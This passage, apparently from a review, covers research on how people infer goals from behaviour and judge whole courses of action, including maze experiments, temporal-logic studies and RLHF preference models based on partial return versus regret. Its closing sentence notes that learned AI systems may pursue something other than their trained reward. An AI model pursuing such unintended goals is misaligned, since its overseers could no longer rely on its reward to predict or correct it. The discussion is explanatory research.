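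Baker and colleagues turned these explanations into three models of what an observer assumes about an agent, and added a rule of thumb based on the latest movement:

- Fixed goal: the agent heads for one place, so any detour is a mistake.
- Changing goal: after each step there is some chance that the agent switches to another goal.
- Subgoal: the agent may call at one other place on the way to its final goal.
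- Motion cue: the agent's goal is probably whatever its last step moved towards.

### Aliens in a maze

In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. The instructions described each dot as an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. A wall stood in the way, and in some mazes it had a gap. The animation paused before the alien reached a goal, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

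The alien's early steps were informative because an alien going to B would have saved steps by using the gap in the wall. When the alien went round the wall instead, people thought A nearly twice as likely as B, even though its latest steps fitted both equally well. If it then took one step towards B, they switched to B. The motion cue ignores the early steps, so it can't explain why people had favoured A. Under the fixed-goal model, those steps still count against B, and people should have switched more slowly. The changing-goal model predicts both judgements.

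In the second experiment, another 16 people saw the path and then said which goal the alien "had in mind" at an earlier point on it. In the third, 23 people watched an alien make four trips to a single marked goal, usually from different starting points. After each trip, they predicted whether the alien would go straight to the goal from a new starting point or pass through a particular square on the way. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgements, corrected for overfitting.

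| Model | During the action | Afterwards | Predicting a new trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Motion cue | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The changing-goal model did best in the first two experiments, but it only narrowly outperformed the motion cue in the first. All four models made similar predictions for most of the clips in the first experiment, and most of the difference came from a few trials with a gap in the wall.

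The subgoal model's 0.58 in the second experiment is weaker evidence against subgoals than it looks. The model assigns the alien a single final goal for the whole path, so its prediction could not change between the points that participants judged. Asking participants what the alien had in mind at a particular moment may also have suggested to them that its goal changed along the way.

The prediction task favoured the subgoal model because only that model expects the agent to make the same stop again. The fixed-goal model always predicts the direct route. The changing-goal model treats a stop as a change of mind, so it expects more changes of mind on the next trip, but not towards any particular place.

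Baker and colleagues also tested how well each model explained the aliens' movements, not just people's judgements about them. The changing-goal model explained the movements best in the first two experiments, and the subgoal model did in the third. The same models had best matched people's judgements in those experiments, so observers may choose the type of goal that best explains the behaviour they see.

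An observer who considers too few types of goal will also think that agents plan worse than they do. In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model could account for detours only as mistakes, so it fitted best with β at 0.5, while the changing-goal model fitted best with β at 2. If two moves differ by 1 in expected cost, an agent with β at 0.5 picks the better one 62 per cent of the time, and an agent with β at 2 picks it 88 per cent.

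### When does a detour become an errand?

An observer could explain any path with enough subgoals, for example by supposing that the agent wanted to visit every square it crossed, in that order. The third maze had 136 squares, which allows 136 single stops, over 18,000 ordered pairs and nearly 2.5 million ordered triples. An observer who spreads belief over that many possibilities gives each one a tiny prior probability, so a stop has to explain a lot of behaviour to outweigh that low prior.

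Suppose our friend can walk to the station directly or past a bakery. The observer initially assigns a probability of 0.9 to her wanting only the station and 0.1 to her wanting the bakery and then the station. Each block she walks lowers her reward by 1, β is 1, and if she wants the bakery she always goes past it. The table gives the observer's probability that she wants the bakery after seeing her walk past it once or twice.

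| Extra blocks past the bakery | After one trip | After two trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.997 |

If roadworks closed the direct route, both explanations would predict the walk past the bakery, and the probability would stay at 0.1 no matter how often she walked that way.

People's predictions in the third experiment followed the same pattern. They inferred a subgoal when the alien repeatedly detoured through the same square, and inferred it more strongly when the detour was longer. They did not infer a subgoal when a wall forced the alien through that square.

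None of this shows that people attribute goals whose steps must come in a certain order. Every trip in the experiment ended at the marked goal, as did both routes that participants chose between. If reaching that goal ended the trip, an alien that wanted to visit two places in either order would still have to make the other stop first. Our friend collected her parcel before her coffee for the same reason, and an ordinary weighted sum was enough to explain her behavior.

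A maze could distinguish the two accounts if the marked goal lay between the start and the other stop, and the alien could cross the goal without ending the trip. An observer who thinks the order matters would expect the alien to cross the goal, reach the other stop and return to the goal, while one who thinks it doesn't matter would expect the alien to finish at the other stop.

### Order that the world imposes

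Someone building a tower has to put the bottom block down first because the blocks above it need support. An observer who knows that the builder wants a tower can predict this without thinking that the builder cares about order. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026) studied how people interpret such behaviour.

Their model of the observer has three levels. The top level consists of actions such as picking up a block, putting it aside and fixing it in its final place. The middle level consists of body movements, with some error in where the hand ends up. The bottom level simulates how the blocks fall or balance. The model searches for plans that lead from the starting arrangement to a final one, and uses softmax to favour plans that take less energy. In one plan, the agent picks up a red block, the blocks resting on it drop into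 their final places, and the agent then only has to put the red block down.

In the first experiment, 60 people answered questions about photographs of five coloured blocks. For some questions, they saw one or two hands grasping blocks and judged which of two final arrangements the person was aiming for. For others, they saw the first and last arrangements and judged which of two first moves the person had made. The model's predictions correlated at 0.88 with people's average preferences.

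Shah and colleagues compared this with several rivals:

- The same planner without the physics simulation.
- For questions about goals, a rule that picks the arrangement whose blocks have the least distance left to travel.
- For questions about first moves, a rule that picks the move leaving the fewest blocks to shift.
- ChatGPT 5, a general-purpose model that can interpret images.

The full model matched people significantly better than all of these. The first rival differs from it only in lacking physics, so that rival's worse fit is good evidence that observers think about what the blocks will do as well as what the person will do. The results describe fairly attentive participants, though, because the researchers used a preregistered rule to exclude anyone who answered repeated questions inconsistently, which removed 23 of the 83 people recruited.

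People also took longer to answer when the model gave the two options similar probabilities (response time and the difference in probability had a correlation of −0.54). In later experiments, 60 new participants judged whether someone had used one hand or two, and another 60 judged how hard it would be to cross a row of platforms. The model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.93 and 0.91, respectively. People thought wooden platforms were harder to cross than stone ones of the same shape, presumably because light platforms topple more easily. The version of the model without physics did not predict this difference.

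In this model, the goal is only the final arrangement of the blocks. The steps have an order because a block can go into its final place only once whatever it rests on is there. People can therefore follow a plan with many ordered steps without attributing an ordered goal.

This may also be true of the friend with her letter. An observer who knows how the post works can assume that she wants the letter to arrive. The observer then keeps track of whether she has a stamp in a model of the world instead of in a reward machine, and her goal is no more complicated than wanting a finished tower.

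### Where do the candidate goals come from?

The mazes had at most three marked goals and the block photographs had two arrangements, but someone watching a stranger in the street has no list of possible goals. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) studied how people infer goals without such a list. Participants played a game called Block Words, in which they guessed the word that someone was spelling by stacking lettered blocks.

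Their model uses the steps taken so far to propose goals in which those steps often occur together (bottom-up), then uses inverse planning to work out how well each goal explains what the person did (top-down). Suppose the words read downwards and someone has put an R on top of an E. The model proposes words ending in "re", such as "fire" and "more". Someone spelling "more" should pick up the O next, so if she picks up the I, "fire" becomes more likely and "more" becomes less likely.

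Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their model with guessing from the letters alone and with exact Bayesian inference over hundreds of words. Their model better matched both people's average guesses and how much those guesses varied. It was about as accurate as exact inference and used a fraction of the computation.

The model also explains a mistake that exact inference wouldn't make. If the first letters suggest a common word, an observer may not think of the rarer word that the person is actually spelling, and so gives it no probability. Exact inference would consider every word from the beginning and give the rare one a low but nonzero probability. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call such mistakes garden-path effects, after sentences that lead readers towards the wrong meaning.

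Like the tower, a stack of letters has to be built from the bottom up, so the order of the steps doesn't show that people attribute ordered goals. But proposing and checking could apply to any type of goal, and it becomes more useful as the number of possible goals grows.

Even a good method can leave several goals possible. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks for a quick Italian dinner, boils water and adds pasta. The robot can't tell from this which sauce the person wants, so it asks, but only when it is uncertain enough about the goal to justify interrupting. People can ask too, but participants in the maze and block experiments could only watch.

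### Goals built from parts

If a person always puts utensils into a pot in order of size, though nothing physical requires that order, the order seems to be part of what the person wants. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses this task as an example of what a robot should be able to learn from one to three demonstrations.

Their robot describes each goal with three building blocks: make something true, do several things in sequence, and keep to a rule while doing something. A program that can interpret images suggests short pieces of code that build such goals from the objects present. A planner then scores each suggestion by how sensible the demonstrations would have been if that were the goal, and the scores guide the next round of suggestions. In new settings, the robot's success rate was higher than that of systems without this kind of inference,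 by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and 28 after three. The results show that this approach can work for a machine, but not that people use it.

A rough calculation suggests why a few demonstrations can be enough. Suppose someone puts three utensils into a pot, and any order takes the same effort. A person who doesn't care about order will put them in from largest to smallest one time in six by chance. If an observer starts with a probability of 0.05 that she wants that order, it rises to 0.24 after one demonstration, 0.65 after two and 0.92 after three.

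The demonstrations have to vary, though. If the largest utensil is always the nearest, she may just be saving effort, and if it is always the heaviest, she may be sorting by weight. Zandonati and colleagues' robot therefore also needs prior expectations about which goals are likely.

A simpler language might join ordinary goals with words such as "and", "or" and "then". Velez-Ginorio and colleagues proposed in 2017 that people attribute desires built in this way. Ten places to visit give ten single goals, but 180 ways of joining two of them: 45 with "and", 45 with "or" and 90 with "then", since "chemist then bakery" differs from "bakery then chemist". The parts can also combine further, as in "chemist or supermarket, then home", and an observer needs to know only the places and the three words to understand all of these goals.

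In some tasks, only certain steps have to come in a fixed order. Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, represent a goal such as making soup as a hierarchy of smaller tasks, some of which must come before others. They assume that the agent favors simpler ways of breaking a task down and picks at random among the steps possible at each moment. If the cook picks up a plate halfway through and the recipe doesn't mention one, their program lowers the probability that the goal is soup, whereas an earlier program of this kind ruled soup out altogether.

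Their method favours goals that take fewer steps. Suppose an observer has seen two steps that fit both a four-step soup and an eight-step stew. If the cook is equally likely to be at any stage, from no steps done to all of them, the chance that she has done exactly two is one in five for the soup and one in nine for the stew. If the two dishes were equally likely beforehand, the soup now has a probability of 0.64. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people also preferred shorter completions. A bias like this would make observers slow to attribute long ordered goals, even to someone who has one.

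People invent goals that depend on order. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024) describes single-player games that people made up, each with scoring rules. The researchers translated the games into small programs that can include conditions about time and can calculate a score from a record of a player's actions.

For example, suppose a game gives one point whenever a ball hits the wall and then lands in a bin.

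| What the ball does | Points |
|---|---|
| Hits the wall, then lands in the bin | 1 |
| Lands straight in the bin | 0 |
| Bounces out of the bin, then hits the wall | 0 |

A reward machine could score this game too, but a program can also count without limit, so it could match letters to stamps no matter how many stamps our friend buys.

The person who makes up a game already knows its rules, though, so these programs are evidence of the goals people can have. To test whether observers attribute such goals, researchers would have to show them someone playing and ask what counts as scoring.

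### Why are formulas so hard to read?

Researchers often write ordered goals in temporal logic, partly because they believe people can read a formula and check that it expresses what they meant. *STL* (2023) tested this belief by asking participants, some with training in formal methods and some without, to judge whether a system that obeyed certain temporal-logic rules would avoid harm and eventually achieve its aim. The paper concludes that such rules are not inherently easy for people to interpret, and that the experts were overconfident about how easy they are.

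People also have trouble writing formulas. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) tested people's understanding of temporal logic with several types of question, and they made far more errors translating English into formulas than on the other types. Some participants were used to writing these formulas in a software tool that can check their meaning, and they may have made fewer errors if they used it despite the instructions.

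Such errors can arise with the word "until". In the usual version of temporal logic, "(not post) until stamp" is true only if she eventually gets a stamp, but someone who says in everyday English that she won't post anything until she has a stamp isn't saying that she will get one.

| What our friend does | True in temporal logic? | True in everyday English? |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a stamp, then posts the letter | Yes | Yes |
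| Buys a stamp and never posts anything | Yes | Yes |
| Never buys a stamp and never posts anything | No | Yes |
| Posts the letter, then buys a stamp | No | No |

A person who reads "until" in the everyday way may add "and eventually stamp" to the formula to be safe. The addition doesn't change the formula's meaning, so the answer is still correct. *Little Tricky Logic* warns that correct answers may hide misunderstandings like this, so counting wrong answers could underestimate how often people misunderstand "until".

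People who recognise an errand from a detour struggle with a formula for the same errand, partly because someone watching our friend only needs to decide which of a few likely goals fits best, whereas someone checking a formula has to consider everything it allows. That includes behaviour nobody would expect, such as posting one letter unstamped before buying a stamp for the next. An observer would have no reason to think about that unless it happened.

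Observers can also use what they know about stamps, shops and people. The formula deliberately omits this knowledge so that a computer can apply it exactly. If we replaced "stamp" and "post" with x and y, the formula would work as before, but a human reader would find it harder to guess what the writer meant.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to people reading formulas, because the studies scored answers differently. The maze experiments used cases with at most one subgoal and measured how closely people's average ratings matched a model's, so nobody could get an answer wrong. The studies of temporal logic marked answers as right or wrong. The maze observers might also do badly if asked exactly what a person's goal would allow. A fair test would present the same goals to the same people as behaviour, as English sentences and as formulas, and ask the same questions about each.

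People may mentally represent goals in something like formulas even if they have difficulty with formulas. Similarly, most people speak their native language grammatically, but few could read a linguist's notation for its rules.

### Would a few subgoals do as well?

A short list of stops explained people's predictions in the third maze experiment almost perfectly, so a sceptic could argue that observers need nothing richer. A list like "bakery, then station" already specifies an order, so the disagreement is mainly about whether people also use "or", "in either order" and "if". These matter when circumstances change, as in the table.

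| What our friend wants | What she does when she starts somewhere else or the weather changes | What a fixed list of stops predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Milk from either of two shops, then home | Goes to whichever shop is more convenient | The same shop as before |
| The chemist and the bakery in either order, then home | Takes whichever round is shorter | The same order as before |
| An umbrella if it is raining, then home | Skips the shop when it is dry | A stop at the shop every day |

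The sceptic could assume the observer uses a new list each day, but would then have the same problem as the changing-goal model. Knowing that she went to the north shop on Monday and the south shop on Tuesday doesn't help the observer predict where she will go on Wednesday, unless the observer sees what the trips had in common.

A better reply is that the observer could say she wants to be at home with milk, and let a planner work out the steps. The same approach works for wanting to be home with both her medicine and her bread, or wanting to stay dry. These goals require only a state that includes what she is carrying and whether she is wet, not a list of stops or words to join them. The first two experiments with blocks support this kind of explanation, since observers seemed to combine a final arrangement with knowledge of how to reach it.

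That reply fails when only the person's own wishes explain the order, as with utensils sorted by size, the rules of a game, or a guard who always patrols four rooms in the same sequence. A list of stops can describe the guard's patrol, but a similar list can't describe the sorting rule, because the next pot may come with different utensils, and "spatula, then brush" doesn't determine the order of a ladle and a fork.

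The mazes, the block photographs and the stacked words included no goals of this kind, so their results fit the sceptic's view but don't really test it. The utensils would make a good test with human observers. Observers would watch someone fill two or three pots in size order, and the test would be whether they could predict the right order for utensils they had never seen, even when the largest one was the furthest away.

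## Do people judge a whole course of behaviour by the sum of its parts?

An observer who knows what someone wants may still have to judge how well things went for that person overall. The value of a holiday, a career or a robot's attempt at a task is usually taken to be its return, the discounted sum of the rewards along the way. Psychologists have tested this idea by asking people to choose between sequences and rate them, and engineers by asking people to compare short clips of a machine doing a task.

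### Sequences that get better

Loewenstein and Prelec report in *Negative Time Preference* that most people find a series that gets steadily worse close to the least attractive arrangement possible, whatever the events are. If people discount later rewards, they should prefer this order because the best things come first. Loewenstein and Sicherman found in 1991 that 83 per cent of respondents preferred a salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over five years to one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000, although anyone with the falling salary could save the early surplus and end up with more.

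People who prefer experiences that improve over time may still be adding up the parts. Suppose three evenings bring enjoyment of 1, 2 and 3. If someone puts weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 on the first, second and third evenings, the rising order is worth 7 to her and the falling order 5. She prefers the rising order because her weights grow with delay instead of shrinking.

Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, keep the two assumptions apart. One is that people are impatient, and the other is that the value of a sequence equals the sum of the values of its parts. They report that both fail when people choose between explicitly described sequences. Their own model allows for a taste for improvement and a taste for spreading good things out. In outline, it is:

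Value = total enjoyment + β × (sum of the lags) − σ × (sum of the sizes of the lags)

The lag after each event is how far a person's enjoyment so far falls short of what an even spread would have given her by then. A positive β favours saving the best for last, and a positive σ favours an even spread. (This β has nothing to do with softmax.)

Suppose our friend is planning three weekends. A dinner out is worth 3 to her and a dinner at home is worth nothing.

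| Plan | Total | Sum of lags | Sum of their sizes | Value if β = 0.1 and σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out, home, home | 3 | −3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Home, out, home | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Out, home, out | 6 | 0 | 2 | 5.0 |
| Home, out, out | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4.8 |

She would rather go out on the second weekend than the first if she is staying at home on the third, but she prefers the first if she is going out on the third. No weighted sum can produce this switch, because the third weekend is the same for both plans in each pair and so cancels out. The switch comes entirely from σ, since setting σ to zero turns the model back into a weighted sum, with weights of 0.9, 1 and 1.1.

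Whether people prefer a sequence that improves also depends on what it consists of. *Better is worse, worse is better* reports a small classroom survey in which students chose between receiving 200 yuan in 26 weeks and 300 yuan in 52 weeks, or the larger sum first. An overwhelming majority chose the larger sum first. The students weren't told that the money was a wage or rent, and people may want a salary to rise because a falling one feels like failure. An observer who expected everyone to save the best for last would have been wrong about most of these students' choices.

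### Peaks, endings and other people's lives

People's memories of an experience also differ from the sum of its parts. In 1993 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people did this and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. Most chose to repeat the longer trial.

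Kahneman and his colleagues explained such results by the peak-end rule, under which people remember an episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last moment, and largely ignore how long it lasted. Suppose both trials start with six ten-second stretches in which the pain is 8, and the long trial adds three more at 7, 6 and 5 as the water warms. The total pain is 48 in the short trial and 66 in the long one. Under the peak-end rule, the short trial scores 8 and the long one (8 + 5) / 2 = 6.5, so the long one seems less bad.

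Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001), in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, asked people to judge someone else's whole life rather than their own pain. Participants read about Jen, a fictional woman who had an extremely happy life and died suddenly and painlessly. In some versions she lived for five more years, which were pleasant but less so than the earlier ones. Participants rated Jen's life lower when it included the extra years, and doubling the length of her life hardly affected their ratings. They also rated a miserable life higher when it included a few more years that were bad but less miserable.

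Suppose Jen's happiness is 9 out of 10 in each of her first 30 years and 6 in each of the extra five.

| How an observer combines the years | Jen dies at 30 | Jen dies at 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 270 | 300 |
| Average | 9 | 8.6 |
| Average of the best year and the last | 9 | 7.5 |

Of these methods, only the sum favours the longer life. Doubling the length of a uniformly happy life doubles the sum but leaves the average and the peak-end score unchanged, and the unchanged scores fit the ratings. It is harder to decide between an ordinary average and the peak-end rule, because both predict a drop and differ only in its size.

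Rating a life is different from choosing one, however. Someone who rates the longer life lower might still be horrified by the suggestion that Jen would have been better off dying at 30. If so, people may add up the years when they decide what would be good for Jen, but do something closer to averaging when they judge her life as a story.

### Two clips with the same return

A common way to teach a machine a reward function is to show a person two short clips of its behaviour, called segments, and ask which is better. A program then searches for the reward function that makes the person's answers most probable. To do this, it needs a preference model, which is a rule that turns rewards into the probability of each answer.

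Nearly all such programs, according to Knox and colleagues, assume that people judge a segment by its partial return, the sum of the rewards within it:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(return of first − return of second)))

This is softmax with two options and β at 1. Knox and colleagues propose replacing partial return with regret, which is how far a segment falls short of the best that the agent could have done from its start. In a world without chance, and without discounting:

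Regret = best return from the start − (return within the segment + best return from the end)

By the same softmax rule, a person is then more likely to choose the segment with the lower regret. Suppose a robot starts five steps from its goal, and each step has a reward of −1. In one segment it takes three steps towards the goal and ends two steps away. In the other it takes three steps in the wrong direction and ends eight steps away.

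| | Ends 2 steps away | Ends 8 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Return within the segment | −3 | −3 |
| Best return from the end | −2 | −8 |
| Best return from the start | −5 | −5 |
| Regret | 0 | 6 |

The partial returns are equal, so the partial-return model gives each segment a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, while the regret model gives the first a 99.8 per cent chance. Knox and colleagues also describe a car that scrapes a wall while escaping a crash, and another that is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet. The second car has the higher partial return because the clip stops before the crash, but most people would presumably say the first car did better.

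The regret model still assumes that people add things up, but they add up how bad each decision was instead of how rewarding each moment was. Each step in the wrong direction reduces the reward by 1 and leaves the robot one step further away, so it adds 2 to the regret, and three such steps add 6.

Regret also can't explain the ratings of Jen's life. If two sequences start in the same place and both run to the end of the task, and chance plays no part, regret ranks them exactly as the sum of rewards does. The two models can rank clips differently because a clip usually stops while there is still reward to gain or lose.

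The difference affects what a program can learn from people's answers. Adding a constant to the reward of every step never changes which of two equally long segments has the higher undiscounted partial return, so a program can't learn the constant from answers based on partial return. But as with the walk to the café, the constant can change the best policy. If each of the robot's steps had a reward of 1 instead of -1, the two segments would still tie, but the robot's best policy would be to stay away from the goal for ever. Knox and colleagues prove that a program can identify the best policies from answers based on regret, if it has unlimited answers about every possible pair of segments.

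### Which model do people's answers fit?

To test the models on people, Knox and colleagues taught participants a game in which a van drives round a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns $50, hitting a sheep loses $50, and each move costs $1 or $2 depending on the road. The grid also has coins to collect and roadblocks to avoid. The participants learned these amounts, drove the van themselves, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who misunderstood the game or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

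The researchers scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to people's answers, so a lower score is better.

| Model | Score | Typical probability given to a person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model predicted people's answers better, but neither model did well. This is partly because participants could say two segments were equally good, and no model of this kind can beat guessing on those answers. The regret model also assumes that people can work out the best route, but the game was hard enough that they often couldn't.

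A more direct test compared pairs of segments with the same difference in partial return. Within each set of such pairs, people still tended to prefer the segment that left the van in a better position compared with where it started, with correlations of at least 0.3. So they were considering what could happen after the segment ended. With small batches of human answers, a program based on regret also learned to drive nearly perfectly more often than one based on partial return. With large batches, both drove nearly perfectly, though the one based on regret usually did slightly better.

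Participants already knew the value of everything in the game, so the experiment shows how people use a known reward to compare behaviour, not how they would judge someone whose wishes they had to guess.

### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to change people's answers to fit the model, rather than look for a better model of the answers. They tried to change how people turned what they wanted into a comparison, but not what they wanted. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the family of methods that includes preference learning.

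The researchers tried three approaches with the delivery game. Some participants saw each segment's partial return or regret on the screen. Others learned to calculate one of these quantities and practised using it. For the rest, the question "Which path do you prefer?" was changed to ask which path had "better immediate outcomes", to encourage them to judge by partial return, or which reflected "better decision-making", to encourage them to judge by regret. The researchers also tested whether training in the delivery game carried over to a new game about a spaceship.

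The table shows how often people chose the segment that the target model ranked higher.

| What the researchers changed | Target model | People in changed group | Agreement in control group | Agreement in changed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the quantity | Partial return | 39 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showed the quantity | Regret | 43 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Trained people | Partial return | 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
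| Trained people | Regret | 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Trained people, then changed the game | Partial return | 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Trained people, then changed the game | Regret | 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changed the question | Partial return | 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Changed the question | Regret | 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing the quantity had a large effect, but designers can't use this method in practice because they would already need to know the reward function. Training worked for both models in the same game, but only for partial return in the new one. Changing the question had a statistically significant effect only for partial return. The paper's summary lists the "better decision-making" question among those that raised agreement with regret, but its detailed figures show that agreement fell slightly.

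The researchers did not try to influence the control groups. In all four experiments, regret matched the control group's answers more often than partial return did, by 7 to 15 percentage points. This supports the earlier result, although several of the same researchers ran both studies and most of the comparisons used the same game.

People also seemed to find regret the more sensible rule. On a scale from 1 to 7, people trained to use regret rated their agreement with it at 6.3 on average, while those trained to use partial return rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2. But in the spaceship experiment, people trained on regret rated their ability to work it out at 4.6, against 6.0 for partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that calculating regret tired people out, and that training them to judge it by intuition might work better.

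A fifth experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so a good decision could turn out badly. Regret does not account for luck, so by that measure someone who buys an overpriced lottery ticket has made the same mistake whether or not she wins. The researchers therefore added a third model, change in expected return, which counts both how things turned out and how promising the final position is. To encourage people to use it, they asked which path people would prefer "to start with". Agreement with this model rose from 67.8 to 69.4 per cent, while agreement with regret fell from 65.9 to 61.2 per cent when the question was about decision-making. Neither change was statistically significant.

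Most groups had only nine or ten people, so one person's habits could noticeably change a result. The checks on understanding and attention excluded 19 of 49 participants in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the experiment that changed the question. Getting people to follow a model more closely also didn't always help the program. After people had learned to use partial return in the delivery game, the program learned a worse reward function from their answers than from the control group's. The researchers attribute this to the problems with identifying a reward function from partial returns.

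People who knew the same rewards gave different answers after different training. Asking whether people judge behaviour by the sum of its rewards may therefore be too simple, since they can be taught to do so but without that training seem to use something closer to regret.

### Letting some moments count for more

Another approach keeps the sum but lets the program learn how much each moment counts. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mention a 2023 model by Kim and colleagues, the Preference Transformer, which scores a segment by a weighted sum of non-Markovian rewards:

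Score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + ... + wₙrₙ

The weight of each step can depend on the whole segment, and a neural network learns both the weights and the rewards from people's comparisons. *Decoding Global Preferences* (Zhu et al., 2024) presents a related method for teams, where the program also has to model how the agents' actions depend on each other.

Such weights might be useful in the cold-water example. A weight of one half on the worst moment and one half on the last gives the peak-end score of 6.5 for the longer trial. The worst moment can come at any time, so the peak-end rule generally requires weights that depend on the segment, not fixed weights for the first moment, the second moment and so on.

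But this flexibility makes the model weak evidence about how people judge. With enough freedom in the weights and rewards, it could reproduce a plain sum, the peak-end rule or regret. If a person preferred the robot that moved towards its goal, the network could learn to give those steps high rewards without representing what the robot might do next. The regret model had only one number to fit to people's answers, the scale of the rewards, so its success in the delivery game is stronger evidence of how people judged. To learn something similar from a network, researchers would have to test it on segments where the rival explanations predict different preferences.

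### Praise that doesn't add up

People also judge behaviour one step at a time, for example when they train a dog. If they thought of praise and scolding as rewards, they would have to give the behaviour they wanted the highest total. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested whether people do this.

In the first experiment, 39 participants trained cartoon dogs to reach a house by following a path and staying out of a garden. Each dog made a single move, and the participant responded on a scale from −1 (a mild but uncomfortable shock) to 1 (a few treats), with scolding and praise in between. Over 24 trials, each participant responded to every possible move.

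They compared two assumptions that a teacher might make about the dog. A reward-maximising dog adds up its treats and scoldings, perhaps discounting later ones, and looks for the behaviour with the highest total. An action-feedback dog takes praise to mean that its last move was right, and scolding to mean that it was wrong. The two dogs can learn different things from the same responses. Suppose the owner gives 0.5 for each of four correct moves along the path, and −0.5 for each of two wrong moves that take the dog back through the garden to where it started. Each lap then earns 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. The action-feedback dog learns to go to the house, but a reward-maximising dog that cares enough about later treats keeps repeating the lap and never goes in.

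Of the 39 participants, 36 gave responses that added up to a net reward for such a lap, with an average total of 1.20. Ho and colleagues grouped people by their response patterns. One group of 17 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 rewarded the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house, so a dog that wanted treats could get them by pacing up and down. Only one participant's responses suited a reward-maximising dog.

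Ninety-two per cent of participants said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, which suggests they thought dogs care about future treats. But it doesn't show that they thought a dog could plan a lap to get that result, and someone who had never imagined the lap would see no reason to prevent it.

The second experiment deals with part of this objection. Another 37 people trained one dog over eight days, and its behaviour seemed to improve. On the last day, the dog walked the lap in front of them. Even then, 24 of the 37 gave it a positive total, and the average across all participants was 0.67. They had gradually reduced their praise for correct moves, as if weaning the dog off rewards, but most hadn't reduced it enough to prevent a positive total.

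Because the dog's moves followed a script, these participants couldn't find out what their praise would teach it. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) added experiments in which people taught programs that learned from their responses. Some programs maximised reward and others treated the responses as signals. The researchers conclude from all their experiments that people have a strong bias towards using rewards and punishments as signals. The 2019 article includes some of the 2015 data, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

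This kind of praise resembles a report of regret. In the robot example, a step towards the goal has a regret of 0 and a step away has a regret of 2. If the robot received rewards of 0 and −2 for these steps, it could never gain by going back and forth. But teachers usually give a positive reward for a step they approve of. If a teacher gives 1 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back, every round trip adds up to 0.5. Her rewards correctly show which step is better, but a robot that adds them up will learn the wrong behaviour.

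She could prevent this by punishing each step back at least as much as she rewards each step forward, or by giving a reward only at the goal. Potential shaping, described earlier, would also prevent it.

People seem to expect others to understand punishment as a message too. *Punishment* reports that people expect a punishment that communicates disapproval without lowering its target's reward to work as well as one that does lower it. In some situations they prefer the kind that only communicates disapproval. If punishment worked only by lowering someone's total reward, that kind should have no effect.

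People's scores for single moves can still come close to a weighted sum of features. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 36 people score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played Set, a card game in which the player looks for three cards that fit together under four rules. The researchers predicted each person's scores from how many of the robot's three cards belonged to the right answer and how many of the four rules its cards satisfied. On average, a weighted sum of these two features explained 84 per cent of the variation in a person's scores. Some of this variation was easy to explain, because correct answers had the highest possible value on both features and nearly always scored close to 10.

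People weighted the two features differently, although everyone was teaching the same game. The number of right cards and the number of rules both had a statistically significant effect on the scores of 20 people. Only the number of right cards had a significant effect for nine people, and only the number of rules for seven. A program that combined everyone's scores without allowing for this could mistake a difference in how people scored for a difference in what they wanted the robot to do.

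Georgiou and colleagues left the robot's earlier moves out of these sums, but their experiment could show whether people reward improvement. On two of the boards, the robot opened with a selection that had none of the right cards and satisfied three rules. On another, it made the same kind of selection after three worse ones. If people score each move only by its own features, they should score these selections the same.

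## How well do people grasp the reward function of a robot or AI system?

If a robot plans its route from a reward function, researchers can compare observers' guesses about its rewards with the function itself, because the programmer has access to it. They can't do this when people guess what a friend wants, so they can only check whether the guesses agree with one another, with a model, or with what the friend does next.

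Checking people's answers against the written reward function suits programs that plan directly from that function. It is less reliable for programs that learned by trial and error, because they may pursue something other than the reward they were trained on.

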